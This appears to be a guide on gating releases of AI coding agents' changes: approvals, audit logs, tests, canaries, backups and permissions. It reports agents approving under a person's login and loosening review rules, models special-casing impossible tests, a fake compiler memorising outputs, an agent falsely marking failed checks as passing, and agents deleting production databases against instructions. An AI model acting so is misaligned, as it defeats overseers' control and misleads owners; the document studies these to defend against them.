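GitHub has since built a feature that addresses this problem, called stacked pull requests, which is still in public preview. *About stacked pull requests* describes how the main branch's rules and checks apply to every pull request in a stack. The stack must merge from the bottom up. According to *Merging stacked pull requests*, a pull request can't merge until every one below it has an approval and passing checks.

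GitHub's *Stacked pull requests* explains that a stack takes its protection rules from the branch its bottom pull request targets, which can be any branch in the repository. An agent could avoid the rules by targeting an unprotected branch, or presumably by chaining ordinary pull requests without registering them as a stack. An owner can prevent this by applying the rules to every branch. An owner can also reasonably leave working branches unprotected and require a full approval and test run for the combined change, as Bashi AI did, provided nobody treats the earlier approvals as evidence for the final code.

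### Approvals that no longer fit the code

An approval is stale when the code has changed since the reviewer gave it. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could add dangerous code after approval, just before a merge. The effect of a merge can also change when nobody edits the branch. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) therefore announced that approvals would go stale if the last version shared by the branch and its target changes after the review.

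Discarding stale approvals creates extra work. From 28 September, GitHub discarded 106 approvals at Bashi AI, on a quarter of the 332 pull requests merged in that time. Only 26 followed new commits on top of the approved code, while 29 followed a routine update from main and 51 followed a rewrite of the branch's history. Reviewers were probably often approving the same change twice, which can get them used to approving without looking.

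Some tools avoid the extra work by weakening the rule. Graphite, which sells software for managing stacks, tells customers in its *GitHub configuration guidelines* to turn the setting off, because its tool may rewrite a branch while merging it. Graphite's replacement discards approvals only after other kinds of change, so an owner who uses it relies on that software to distinguish a harmless rewrite from new code.

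As another compromise, GitHub can keep old approvals but require the latest version to be approved by someone other than the person who last pushed code. GitHub recommends discarding stale approvals instead if the owner is worried that someone might add unapproved content. When agents share people's logins, this rule also ensures only that a different account approved the code.

PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, defines approval more strictly for an agent that takes approved pull requests through testing and merging. In PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026), a maintainer's approval covers the exact state of the code and all the text visible on the page when it is given. If anything arrives later from a source the project doesn't trust, the harness stops. Including the text makes sense because the agent reads it, and a late comment could contain instructions.

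An approval can also match the code and still misrepresent the reviewer's decision. Just after the study period, one of Bashi AI's engineers approved two pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both pull requests without the fix. A reviewer with a condition should request changes instead, because that blocks the merge. But by default, anyone with write access, which could include an agent, can dismiss a request for changes if the reviewer isn't available. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes a setting that limits this power to people, teams and apps the owner lists.

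### Recording who decided

Manji recommends giving each agent its own GitHub identity, so that the history distinguishes its actions from a person's. Even colleagues at Bashi AI couldn't always tell whether a person or an agent had prepared a pull request, and the two engineers rated their ability to do so at 2 and 3 out of 5. Labels didn't solve this, because 428 pull requests from Manji's account showed no sign of an agent. Transcripts show that agents opened 330 of the 342 that Manji could check.

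A separate identity doesn't stop an agent from approving changes, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also allows an account to submit reviews. Manji's solution is to list only people as code owners and require a code owner's approval. Agents can then still comment and approve, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule. This leaves several gaps:

- The rule covers only files that have a listed owner. The list should therefore cover the whole repository, including the file that contains the list.
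- One owner's approval is enough, even if a file has several, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. If an agent opens a pull request under its own identity, the developer who requested the change could presumably approve it alone. GitHub excludes the requester's approval for its own Copilot agent, but the owner may have to enforce this separately for other agents.
- Administrators are exempt unless the owner extends the rule to them.
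- An agent that can use a listed person's login can still approve as that person.

The last gap would undo the whole arrangement, so people should approve from accounts whose credentials never sit on a machine where agents run.

Manji also recommends recording who made each decision and which session carried it out. If the agent can write this record, it can report a decision that nobody made, so the record has to come through a channel the agent can't use, like the ticket system in Anthropic's insurance example. Where the owner allows automated approval, the record should identify the reviewing system and the rule that let it approve. Anthropic logs its AI reviewers' reasons, but those reasons don't establish that anyone authorized the reviewers to decide.

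An approval record shows that a person accepted a change, but not that they thought about it. Practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* said they valued clear statements of who owns an AI-written change and where the code came from. The survey didn't include observations of reviews, and it doesn't show whether such statements change decisions.

### Logging changes to the gate

The owner also needs a history of the rules, because a merge that looks irregular may have been allowed at the time, and one that looks normal may have happened while the rules were off. GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization* describes a log of who did what and when. It covers the last 180 days, and only the organization's owners can open it. GitHub keeps Git events for seven days, according to its *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise*. An owner who may face questions about older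 releases should copy the log somewhere that agents can't edit.

Bashi AI's GitHub plan didn't include automated access to this log, so Manji had to reconstruct the history from transcripts and the company's change log. Agents had helped write the change log, and it listed the failed checks as passing.

An alert can flag a change to the review rules soon enough for someone to act on it. Datadog's *GitHub review settings altered to skip review after PR push* fires when someone stops GitHub from discarding stale approvals or from requiring approval of the last push. It would not have caught the changes at Bashi AI, where agents altered the number of required approvals and the exemption for administrators. Alerts need to cover every setting that can let code merge with less review.

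Even a complete log needs interpretation. *GitHub Audit logs queries*, by the security monitoring vendor Panther, notes that GitHub logs a bypass of branch protection but not what happened during it. Panther suggests searching for the same user's other actions around that time. If agents share a person's login, the search will mix their actions with the person's, so the log is much more useful once agents have their own identities.

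### What one company's records can establish

No auditor has yet assessed Bashi AI's evidence. Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to examine the changes that reached production, including 43 of the 71, and to assume that he approved them personally. The company plans to disclose that agents submitted these approvals. An auditor might accept the disclosure, ask for proof of each decision or conclude that the control failed.

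The study covers one company and one repository, and full enforcement lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, had administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and manages the two engineers who answered the survey. Claude helped to analyze the data and draft the paper. Outsiders can't check the transcripts, which are confidential. The case is good evidence that a team can pass its own gate every time without being able to show who decided, but it doesn't show how common this is. The study also doesn't test the main remedies, because agents were still using Manji's account three days after it ended.

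### When missing evidence should block a release

If evidence is missing, the owner should get a new approval and a new test run for the revision about to go out. At Bashi AI, nobody can reconstruct who made the earlier decisions, but a new approval would establish who accepts the change now. An emergency procedure can let an urgent fix go out before approval, as long as a person reviews it soon afterwards and the next ordinary release waits for that review.

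**Block any release containing an agent's change unless records that the agent could not have written or altered show who accepted the exact revision and which checks it had passed.**

Those records must include:

- the revision that each approval and check refers to, and the release that contains it, including any change assembled from a stack;
- the identity of the agent that prepared the change and the name of the person who requested it;
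- a current approval of that revision, given before the gate opened, either by a named person through an account no agent can use or, where the owner allows automated approval, by an identified system under a rule that a named person authorized;
- the specific run of each required check on that revision, from the source the owner named, with times showing that it finished before the gate opened;
- every change to the release rules and every bypass since the previous release, with who made it, why, and what went through in the meantime.

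## What tests must show before a release

A passing check shows only that the tests found no fault, so its value depends on what share of faults the tests catch. Suppose 5% of an agent's changes are defective, and the tests catch 80% of those and never fail a good change. Out of 10,000 changes, 500 are defective and the tests stop 400 of them. Of the 9,600 changes that pass, 100 (about 1%) are still defective. At 400 changes a week, about four defective ones would get through.

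| Share of defects the tests catch | Defective changes that pass, out of 10,000 changes | Share of passing changes that are defective |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 | 0.3% |
| 80% | 100 | 1.0% |
| 60% | 200 | 2.1% |
| 40% | 300 | 3.1% |
| 0% | 500 | 5.0% |

Tests probably catch fewer defects when the same agent wrote both the code and the tests, because both can contain the same misunderstanding. Older tests avoid this problem, but they often don't run the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five agents. According to a summary in *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents added in Java but only 27.0% in Python. Error-handling code was poorly covered in both languages. In an online shop, that could include the code that runs when the payment service doesn't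 respond. Even when a test runs a line, it may not check the result.

### Retries

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, so an agent that keeps rerunning one until it passes will usually get a pass. If the test fails 60% of the time, the chance of at least one pass is about 78% in three runs (1 − 0.6³) and 92% in five.

A defect in the software can also make a test fail intermittently. Suppose the discount fix charges a customer twice when two requests arrive together, which happens in three out of five test runs. Every failure is correct, and retrying hides a serious defect. QA Wolf reports a bug only after three failed attempts, so it would miss this one 78% of the time, assuming the different conditions it uses for retries didn't change the failure rate.

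An owner can't simply ban retries, because if each of 400 tests wrongly fails 1% of the time, only about 2% of full runs will pass. But the record should include every run, because the last result doesn't show how many failures came before it. The owner could allow automatic retries for tests already known to be flaky, and require an explanation when any other test fails and then passes.

### When a change edits its own check

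Soualhi and Suleiman use the term "circular verification failure" for a pull request that alters the workflow that tests it. In the shop's case, it could happen like this:

1. The agent's discount fix breaks a test for orders with two discounts.
2. In the same pull request, the agent edits the workflow file, which lists the tests to run. The new list leaves out the folder containing that test.
3. The platform runs the edited workflow. The remaining tests pass, and the required check reports success under its usual name.
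4. Auto-merge accepts the change, or a reviewer sees the passing check and reads only the discount code.
5. The edited workflow is now on the main branch, so later changes skip the same tests.

The agent may have made the edit for an innocent reason, such as speeding up the tests. The last step can do more damage than the faulty discount. If the missing test folder caught a quarter of the defects that the full set caught, the tests now catch 60% of defects instead of 80%, and the share of passing changes that are defective doubles to about 2%. An attacker could also edit a workflow to run their own code on the build machines, an attack known as poisoned pipeline execution.

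Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, found that 2,383 agent pull requests, about 7% of the sample, changed pipeline files. Builds succeeded 75.59% of the time for pull requests that changed GitHub's workflow files and 74.87% for the others. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code. But some of those successes came from workflows that the pull request had just edited, so a successful build could mean either that the change was sound or that it made the check easier to pass.

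For three agents, builds succeeded significantly more often when the agent had edited a workflow. Copilot's success rate was about 75% with workflow edits and 69% without. Ghaleb suggests that agents may take more care with these files, test them more or make simpler changes. Weaker checks would also raise the success rate, and the study doesn't rule them out.

Maintainers don't seem to be much more cautious about changes to pipeline files. They merged 67.77% of the pull requests that touched these files and 71.80% of the rest. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted agent pull requests by purpose instead, and found that maintainers merged 79% of those meant to change continuous integration, compared with about 71% overall.

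None of the systems that Barnes and colleagues examined lets an agent change the pipeline's rules without human approval, but a person may merge such a change without reading it. This seems to have happened with many of the mixed changes that Soualhi and Suleiman studied.

An owner can stop an agent from weakening the required checks on its own pull request by running them from a workflow that the pull request can't alter, such as the version already on the main branch. But the old workflow can't show whether a legitimate edit to the pipeline works, so that edit should go in a separate pull request for a person to review. Before accepting it, the team can run the new workflow on one revision that should pass and on several with known defects. If a defect that the old workflow caught now passes, the edit has weakened the check.

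### How agents make tests pass

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes several ways an agent can pass tests without doing the work. The agent can change the system that runs the tests, change the tests or their expected results, or write code that fits only the tests it can see.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Anthropic's models programming tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so a model could pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. All the cheating was on the half of the tasks in which one expected answer was wrong. Sonnet cheated on 43% of those. In the other half, the tests contradicted each other.

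None of the models that cheated left an edited test behind. They wrote code that handled the failing case separately, so a rule that protects only test files would have missed every cheat. The tasks were impossible by design, so these rates don't show how often the models cheat on ordinary work. But real test suites also contain wrong expected answers, and an agent that encounters one may write code to match it instead of reporting the mistake.

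A one-sentence instruction not to write special cases for tests reduced Sonnet's cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to one. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) found that telling agents not to replace missing dependencies, the outside code a program needs, made fabrication less common but didn't prevent it. Instructions are therefore worth including, but they don't replace a release gate. Owners should also ask agents for a final report. In Ghosh's study, the models admitted every special case when asked, but Sonnet and Opus never mentioned one unprompted.

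On larger tasks, an agent can pass the visible tests and still build something that doesn't work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 30 programs, ranging from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set that combined those features. Most scored close to 100% on the visible tests and much lower on the withheld ones. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the withheld ones, because its features couldn't share information.

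In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. This fake compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the withheld ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the withheld ones, but the search software chose the fake because it did better on the visible tests. An owner who keeps whichever of an agent's versions has the best test score could make the same mistake.

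Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI call the whole gap between the two scores "reward hacking", although they found deliberate exploits were rare. An honest programmer might also do worse on the withheld tests, because getting features to work together is harder than building each one separately. The tasks required writing whole programs, so the gap would probably be smaller for a small change like the shop's discount fix.

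Some evidence also suggests that agents do not routinely weaken tests. Milanese and colleagues examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories. Within the same repository and for changes of similar size, the odds of deleting tests were 23–49% lower for pull requests involving agents than for human ones. Agents were also less likely to modify tests, and when they did, they more often added assertions, the statements that check a result.

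The study covers only merged pull requests, so reviewers may already have rejected the worst test deletions. Agents can also make a mistake by leaving an old test unchanged. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the changed behavior. For example, if a shop's test checks only that a discounted price appears, it will still pass when the price is wrong.

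### Passing tests and being fit to merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a change can pass its tests and still not be fit to merge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed SWE-bench's automated tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

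Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the share of the agents' fixes that maintainers would merge was still 24.2 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass.

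Maintainers rejected some of the pull requests because they broke other code or didn't fix the bug, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the rejected half were not necessarily all dangerous. The agents also had only one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a developer can usually revise a pull request. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

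A better model would not change the tests' limits. They can't detect that a fix solves the wrong problem unless someone has written a test for the right one. If an owner lets a change merge without human review, something other than the tests has to show that the change does what the requester wanted.

### Tests the agent can't edit

Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends writing a test before fixing a bug. The agent reproduces the bug in a test, someone confirms that it fails for the expected reason, and the team saves the test. The agent then fixes the code while a hook stops it from editing test files. Alternatively, a reviewer can reject any fix that changes a test.

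Anthropic says that passing a test is "proof the bug is gone" if the test existed before the fix and the agent couldn't rewrite it. That is too strong, because Ghosh's models cheated on tests without changing them. Passing is better evidence if the test covers several inputs and a person has checked the expected answers.

Some changes require new expected results. If the shop decides to round totals instead of items, the old tests should fail until someone updates them. Locking the test suite delays this work because a person has to approve the new results. The owner also needs to check that the lock is active. Anthropic's sample settings for regulated companies run only centrally managed hooks, so a hook that protects test files would not run if it were kept in the repository's own settings.

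GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook* suggests a pipeline job that fails if the number of tests drops, because agents deleting tests is "a known failure mode". This job takes little effort to add, but an agent could keep the same number of tests and remove the checks inside them. The sample job also compares the count with a file in the repository and passes if that file is missing. The owner should therefore protect this file, along with any files of expected output that tests use.

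GitLab advises teams to enforce rules in the pipeline because agents can ignore written instructions. But its sample protects the pipeline file with a written instruction to check with the team before editing it. An owner should enforce that rule by requiring review of any change to the file.

### Withheld tests and planted defects

An owner can keep some tests where the agent can't read them and run them on the finished change. This makes it harder for the agent to fit its code to the tests, but someone has to write and maintain them. The hidden tests should cover important combinations, such as a discount on an order with tax and a partial refund. The agent learns more about these tests from each detailed failure message, so the team should replace some of the tests regularly and limit how many times an agent can submit the same change.

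Showing the agent more tests takes fewer resources but doesn't reliably narrow the gap between its scores on visible and withheld tests. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but rose by 25 points for the compiler.

A team can use planted defects to measure its tests as well as its reviewers. If the tests catch 160 out of 200, their true catch rate for similar defects is probably between 74% and 85%. If 5% of changes are defective, an owner willing to accept one defective change in every 200 that pass would need tests that catch just over 90% of defects. Running a 20-minute suite 200 times, once for each defect, takes about 67 hours of computing time, though many runs can happen at once.

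As with reviewers, the sample should include mistakes that the current agent has made. Software can generate simpler defects, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, but tests may catch these much more easily. The team should repeat the exercise when it changes the model.

### Testing the release itself

Test results must come from the head revision, including any recent changes from the main branch. The release gate can check this by comparing versions, as the gate in Anthropic's insurance example does for approvals. The drawback is that tests have to run again whenever the code changes, even if the change seems unrelated.

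Tests of application code are little help in checking changes to servers, networks and databases. Tools such as Terraform can first produce a plan that lists what they will create, alter or destroy. The plan might show, for example, that a one-line edit that seems to rename a database will delete it and create an empty one. A person should approve the plan, and the tool should then apply exactly what was approved. If the live system has changed in the meantime, the team needs a new plan. Long plans take time to read, and no plan shows whether the new setup will cope with real traffic.

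A trial in a production-like environment can reveal some of these problems. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend that agents run the pipeline locally before opening a pull request, and that benchmarks test infrastructure changes in short-lived environments. An owner can also run release checks in a short-lived environment, provided the pipeline builds it from approved dependencies. If the agent sets up the environment, a fabricated dependency could make the trial pass.

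Running a realistic copy of production is expensive, and using customer data in it creates a privacy risk. The copy will also differ from production in ways nobody has noticed, so the team may still need a canary release.

### When test evidence should block a release

**Block any release containing an agent's change unless every required check has passed on the exact revision being released, using tests and pipeline settings that the agent could not change without separate human approval.**

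A skipped, canceled or missing check should count as a failure, even if the platform accepts it. The test evidence must include:

- every run of each required check on that revision, with the reason for any retry;
- the number of tests that ran, and a list of any that the change removed, skipped or altered;
- for a bug fix, a test that failed on the old code for the expected reason and passes on the new code, and that the agent could not edit while making the fix;
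- for an infrastructure change, the plan that a person approved and a record that the tool applied that same plan;
- for a high-risk change, a pass on tests withheld from the agent and a successful trial in a production-like environment;
- a recent measurement of how many planted defects the tests catch, which must meet a minimum that the owner set in advance.

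## Which changes can be rolled back

Even good tests miss some faults, so anyone who lets agents release changes without approval relies on the team to undo the bad ones. Rolling back a release reinstalls the old code, but it doesn't remove records the new code wrote, recall emails it sent or return money it took. An owner can therefore sort changes by what would still be different an hour after a rollback.

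| Change | How the team undoes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Code or a feature flag | Reinstall the old version or turn the flag off | Records the new code wrote and anything it sent |
| Configuration | Restore the saved settings | Effects while the settings were live, which may include locking the team out |
| Schema migration that adds something | Leave the addition unused or remove it | Usually nothing |
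| Schema migration that removes something | Restore a backup | A gap covering everything since that backup |
| Deleted data | Cancel the deletion in time or restore a backup | The same gap, if the team needs the backup |
| Exposed secret | Replace it | Whatever someone did with it first |
| Published package | Withdraw the version | Copies that other people have installed |
| Sent message | Send a correction | The original, which people may have acted on |
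| Payment | Refund it | Fees, overdrafts and annoyed customers |

A schema migration is a change to the structure of a database, such as adding or removing a column.

The online shop's discount fix changes the code that sets how much customers' cards are charged. If the fix overcharged customers, a rollback would prevent further overcharging, but the shop would still have to refund the earlier charges. The owner should therefore classify a change by the effects it can have.

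### Canary releases and automatic rollback

Code is usually the easiest thing to undo, especially during a canary release, which typically has three steps:

1. The pipeline installs the new version beside the old one and sends it 1% of traffic, keeping each customer on one version.
2. It compares the two versions over the same few minutes. Comparing the new version with yesterday's figures could confuse a fault with a sale or a quiet morning.
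3. If the new version does clearly worse, or its measurements stop arriving, the pipeline sends all traffic back to the old version without waiting for a person. Otherwise, it raises the share in stages and compares again at each one.

The old version has to stay installed until the last stage ends, or the pipeline has nothing to switch back to. The shop should also compare a business figure, such as the average discount per order, as well as error rates, because a page that shows the wrong price still loads normally.

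Suppose the shop gets 1,000 requests a second, and its pipeline needs five minutes to detect a fault and two to reverse the release. A 1% canary receives 10 requests a second, so 4,200 requests reach the faulty version in those seven minutes. A full release would expose 420,000. If the fault breaks one request in five, 840 fail instead of 84,000.

A canary that exposes few requests to a change is also more likely to miss a rare fault. This one handles 3,000 requests in five minutes. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, the chance that none of those requests triggers it is (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%.

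| How often the fault occurs | Chance that a 5-minute canary shows no failure | Chance that a 50-minute canary shows no failure | Failures per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request in 1,000 | 5% | Almost 0% | 86,400 |
| 1 request in 10,000 | 74% | 5% | 8,640 |
| 1 request in 100,000 | 97% | 74% | 864 |

A failure that appears during a canary can still go unnoticed. Suppose the canary receives 10 requests a second, or 3,000 in five minutes. If the old version fails once in 1,000 requests, the team expects about three failures in that time, and a new fault in one request in 10,000 adds 0.3 on average. An 80% chance of detecting that increase would require roughly 800,000 requests, which would take about 22 hours. A larger canary would detect it sooner but expose more customers to the fault.

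These figures assume that faults occur at random, but many don't. For example, a canary run in the middle of the month won't trigger a fault that affects only month-end invoices.

An agent could rerun a canary until it passes, as it could with an AI review or a flaky test. So after an automatic rollback, the pipeline should block that revision until a person has looked at the cause.

Limiting the traffic sent to a new version doesn't necessarily limit damage to data, because the old and new versions normally share one database. If the new version contains a command that deletes old orders, a single request can delete them for every customer.

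### Changing a database in stages

A schema migration can make it impossible to roll back the code. If a release renames a column, the old code will look for the old name and fail. Engineers avoid this by splitting the migration into stages, a method often called "expand and contract". Suppose the shop wants to store discounts in pence instead of pounds:

1. Add an empty pence column, which the current code ignores.
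2. Release code that writes to both columns but still reads pounds.
3. Copy the discounts on old orders into the pence column and check that the two columns agree.
4. Release code that reads pence but still writes to both.
5. Once the new column has proved reliable, release code that stops writing pounds.
6. Some weeks later, delete the pounds column.

Through step 4, the pounds column stays current, so the team can return to any earlier version, though it may have to repeat the copying. After step 5, new orders have no value in pounds, and the team can safely go back only to the code from step 4, while step 6 destroys data. An owner could let an agent release the first four steps under the ordinary conditions and require a person to approve the last two.

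Many database tools let a developer write a script that reverses a migration. If the migration deleted a column, the script can recreate the column but not its contents. The script would still pass a test on an empty database, so the team should test it on a copy that contains data and compare the records from before the migration with those after the rollback.

### How PocketOS lost its database

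PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. It lost its production database on Friday, 24 April 2026, a date that Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* confirms. A day later, its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened:

1. A Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that some login details didn't match.
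2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions.
4. It sent Railway one request to delete the volume. The volume held the production database, and Railway's software deleted it at once.

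The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane, and PocketOS lost its backups along with the volume. Railway's *Backups* warns that "wiping a volume deletes all backups."

Because the agent had a production credential, its request bypassed the release pipeline, including any canary. Anyone deleting the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to cancel. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, that requests sent directly by software had no such delay. Whether PocketOS could undo the deletion on its own therefore depended on which route the agent used.

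### What PocketOS recovered

When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, the newest it could recover. Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent Saturday helping the companies rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

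Railway recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post in which Crane announces it, dated Monday, 27 April. Time zones could explain the difference. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data", while Tom's Hardware says "apparently in full". In the quoted posts, Crane confirms the recovery but doesn't say whether anything was missing.

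Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say the restore took 30 minutes. Cooper counts from when Railway connected with Crane, not from the deletion. Crane's first post already quotes a reply from Cooper, so it isn't clear when the 30 minutes began. PocketOS was without its recent data for more than 30 hours, and probably for about two days.

It is also unclear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up backups. But he also says the deletion made PocketOS's own backups "look unavailable", which suggests they may have survived. An owner shouldn't treat this kind of recovery as a rollback plan. PocketOS couldn't reach either kind of backup, and it got its data back because Railway had a copy and senior staff stepped in, during or after a public complaint that eventually drew more than 6.8 million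 views.

Railway's *Undoable deletes* (2026) announced that volume deletions requested by software now also wait 48 hours. Abdelwahab says Railway delays deleting the backups too. These delays would have let PocketOS undo the deletion, since Crane was asking Railway for help within ten minutes. But a 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, which is too soon if nobody at the company checks until Monday.

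The delay also applies only when a whole volume is deleted. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a post on Railway's help forum, a customer called docrocket-mad described losing a business's bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database. The customer asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. According to the reply marked as the solution, Railway's safeguards cover deleted volumes, but this volume was intact, and Railway can't reverse individual database commands. The customer had no backup and was left trying to rebuild the data from the database's own files. An agent with access to a database could send the same command.

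### Replit's agent and the rollback that worked

An agent can also wrongly report that deleted data is gone for good, as happened in an earlier incident. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service that builds and hosts applications with an AI agent. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite instructions not to proceed without human approval.

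The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, making a rollback impossible. The AI Incident Database reproduces his post of 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Replit confirmed that the database was restored from a backup and blamed the agent's claim on "hallucination". SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback.

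heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit was using one database for previews, tests and production. That design exposed the live data to the agent, but it may also explain why the rollback worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes documentation saying that a rollback included database changes and affected the "entire development environment", which at the time used the same database as production.

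Replit has since separated the databases, which is safer but complicates recovery. It now warns that a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default, and that production data must be restored separately to an earlier moment. Someone who rolls back the application without knowing this will have old code running on damaged data. Replit (2025) also announced in October that it would keep deleted databases for seven days, which is safer than 48 hours for a mistake made on a Friday.

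Lemkin's agent said data was lost when it could be recovered. The PocketOS agent made a more dangerous mistake by deleting data in production. When Crane asked why, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's later account of its own behavior isn't reliable evidence of the cause. Agents can therefore be wrong about both what an action will destroy and what the team can recover. The owner should decide in advance which actions are reversible and keep written recovery instructions where people can find them without asking the agent.

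### Backups that work and that an agent can't delete

Crane also discussed the deletion on the forum Hacker News, as jeremyccrane, in *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*. One commenter there said they would want a second backup, held with a different provider, that no key used on a server or in automation could delete. The backup software's key should therefore let it add copies but not remove or overwrite them.

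Another commenter mentioned deletion protection, an Amazon cloud feature that someone has to switch off with a separate request before deleting a resource. This prevents many accidents, but an agent whose key can also switch off the protection can still delete the resource with two requests instead of one.

The age of the backups matters too. Railway offers daily copies kept for six days, weekly ones kept for 27 and monthly ones kept for 89. Suppose an agent's change starts corrupting delivery addresses and the shop notices ten days later. By then, every daily copy contains bad addresses. The newest clean weekly copy could be 17 days old, in which case restoring all of it would erase more than two weeks of orders. To keep those orders, the shop would need to extract only the addresses from the old copy, which is slower and easier to get wrong.

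A backup may also fail to restore. Another Railway customer, mycal2, had backups, but each attempt to restore one created a volume that never connected to the database, and Railway's software later removed it (*Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*). The customer was still waiting about four days after an employee escalated the case. Railway eventually recovered the data by another method and admitted that the normal restore "was never going to work".

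A restore test finds this kind of problem before an emergency. The team restores the latest backup to a separate system, starts the application on it and compares the records with production. Railway restores its backups only into the same project and environment, so a team using Railway would need its own exported copy to run this test.

The test should also measure how much recent data is missing and how long the restore took. If the shop takes 2,000 orders a day and backs up once a day, it could lose up to 2,000 orders. If the restore takes three hours, the shop may be closed for at least that long.

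### Changes with no rollback

A team can sometimes add a way to undo an action that doesn't have one. The shop could hold emails in a queue for half an hour before sending them, or reserve money on a customer's card and collect it later. Abdelwahab summarizes Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". A delay helps only if someone or something checks for mistakes before it ends.

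The team can also start with a small batch. If 1% of the emails in a mailing are wrong, a first batch of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong email. A person can read that batch before the other 200,000 emails go out. The first batch still can't be recalled, so it should go to employees if possible.

If a change still can't be rolled back, a person should decide whether to accept the consequences. As well as the code, they should see the exact records the agent will delete, the number of people it will contact or the total it will charge, along with the worst plausible result. If they can't get this information, the change should wait.

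Secrets are exposed by accident, so requiring prior approval helps little. The owner needs a rehearsed way to replace each production key quickly and check what anyone did with the old one.

### When a missing rollback should block a release

**Block any release containing an agent's change unless the team has rehearsed the rollback, tested a restore of any data at risk, and stored a backup of that data where the agent's credentials can't reach it. If the team can't undo an effect of the change, block the release until a named person has accepted that effect.**

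A team doesn't need a new rehearsal for every release. An ordinary code change can rely on a recent rehearsal for the same kind of change, and a spelling correction that puts no data at risk doesn't need a restore test. Before the release, the owner should have:

- the date, result and duration of the last rehearsed rollback, which must have shown that the old code works with the current database;
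- the date and result of the last restore test, with the amount of data missing and the time it took, both within limits the owner set in advance;
- confirmation that no credential available to an agent can delete the backup, shorten how long the team keeps it or switch off its protection;
- for a canary release, the share of traffic, the duration, the measurements and the thresholds for automatic rollback, none of which the agent can change;
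- a list of the effects that would remain after a rollback, with a named person's decision on each one that the team can't undo.

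## Who holds the authority to change production

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token its owners had created for managing web domains. Narrower permissions on that token would have prevented the deletion, while a better rollback would only have limited the damage. An owner therefore has to know what each agent can change as well as what it is supposed to change.

An owner should grant three permissions separately:

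- Permission to merge lets an agent add code to the shared branch.
- Permission to deploy lets it install accepted code on production systems.
- Permission to change the gate lets it alter the conditions for the other two, such as the required checks, the list of reviewers or the cloud roles.

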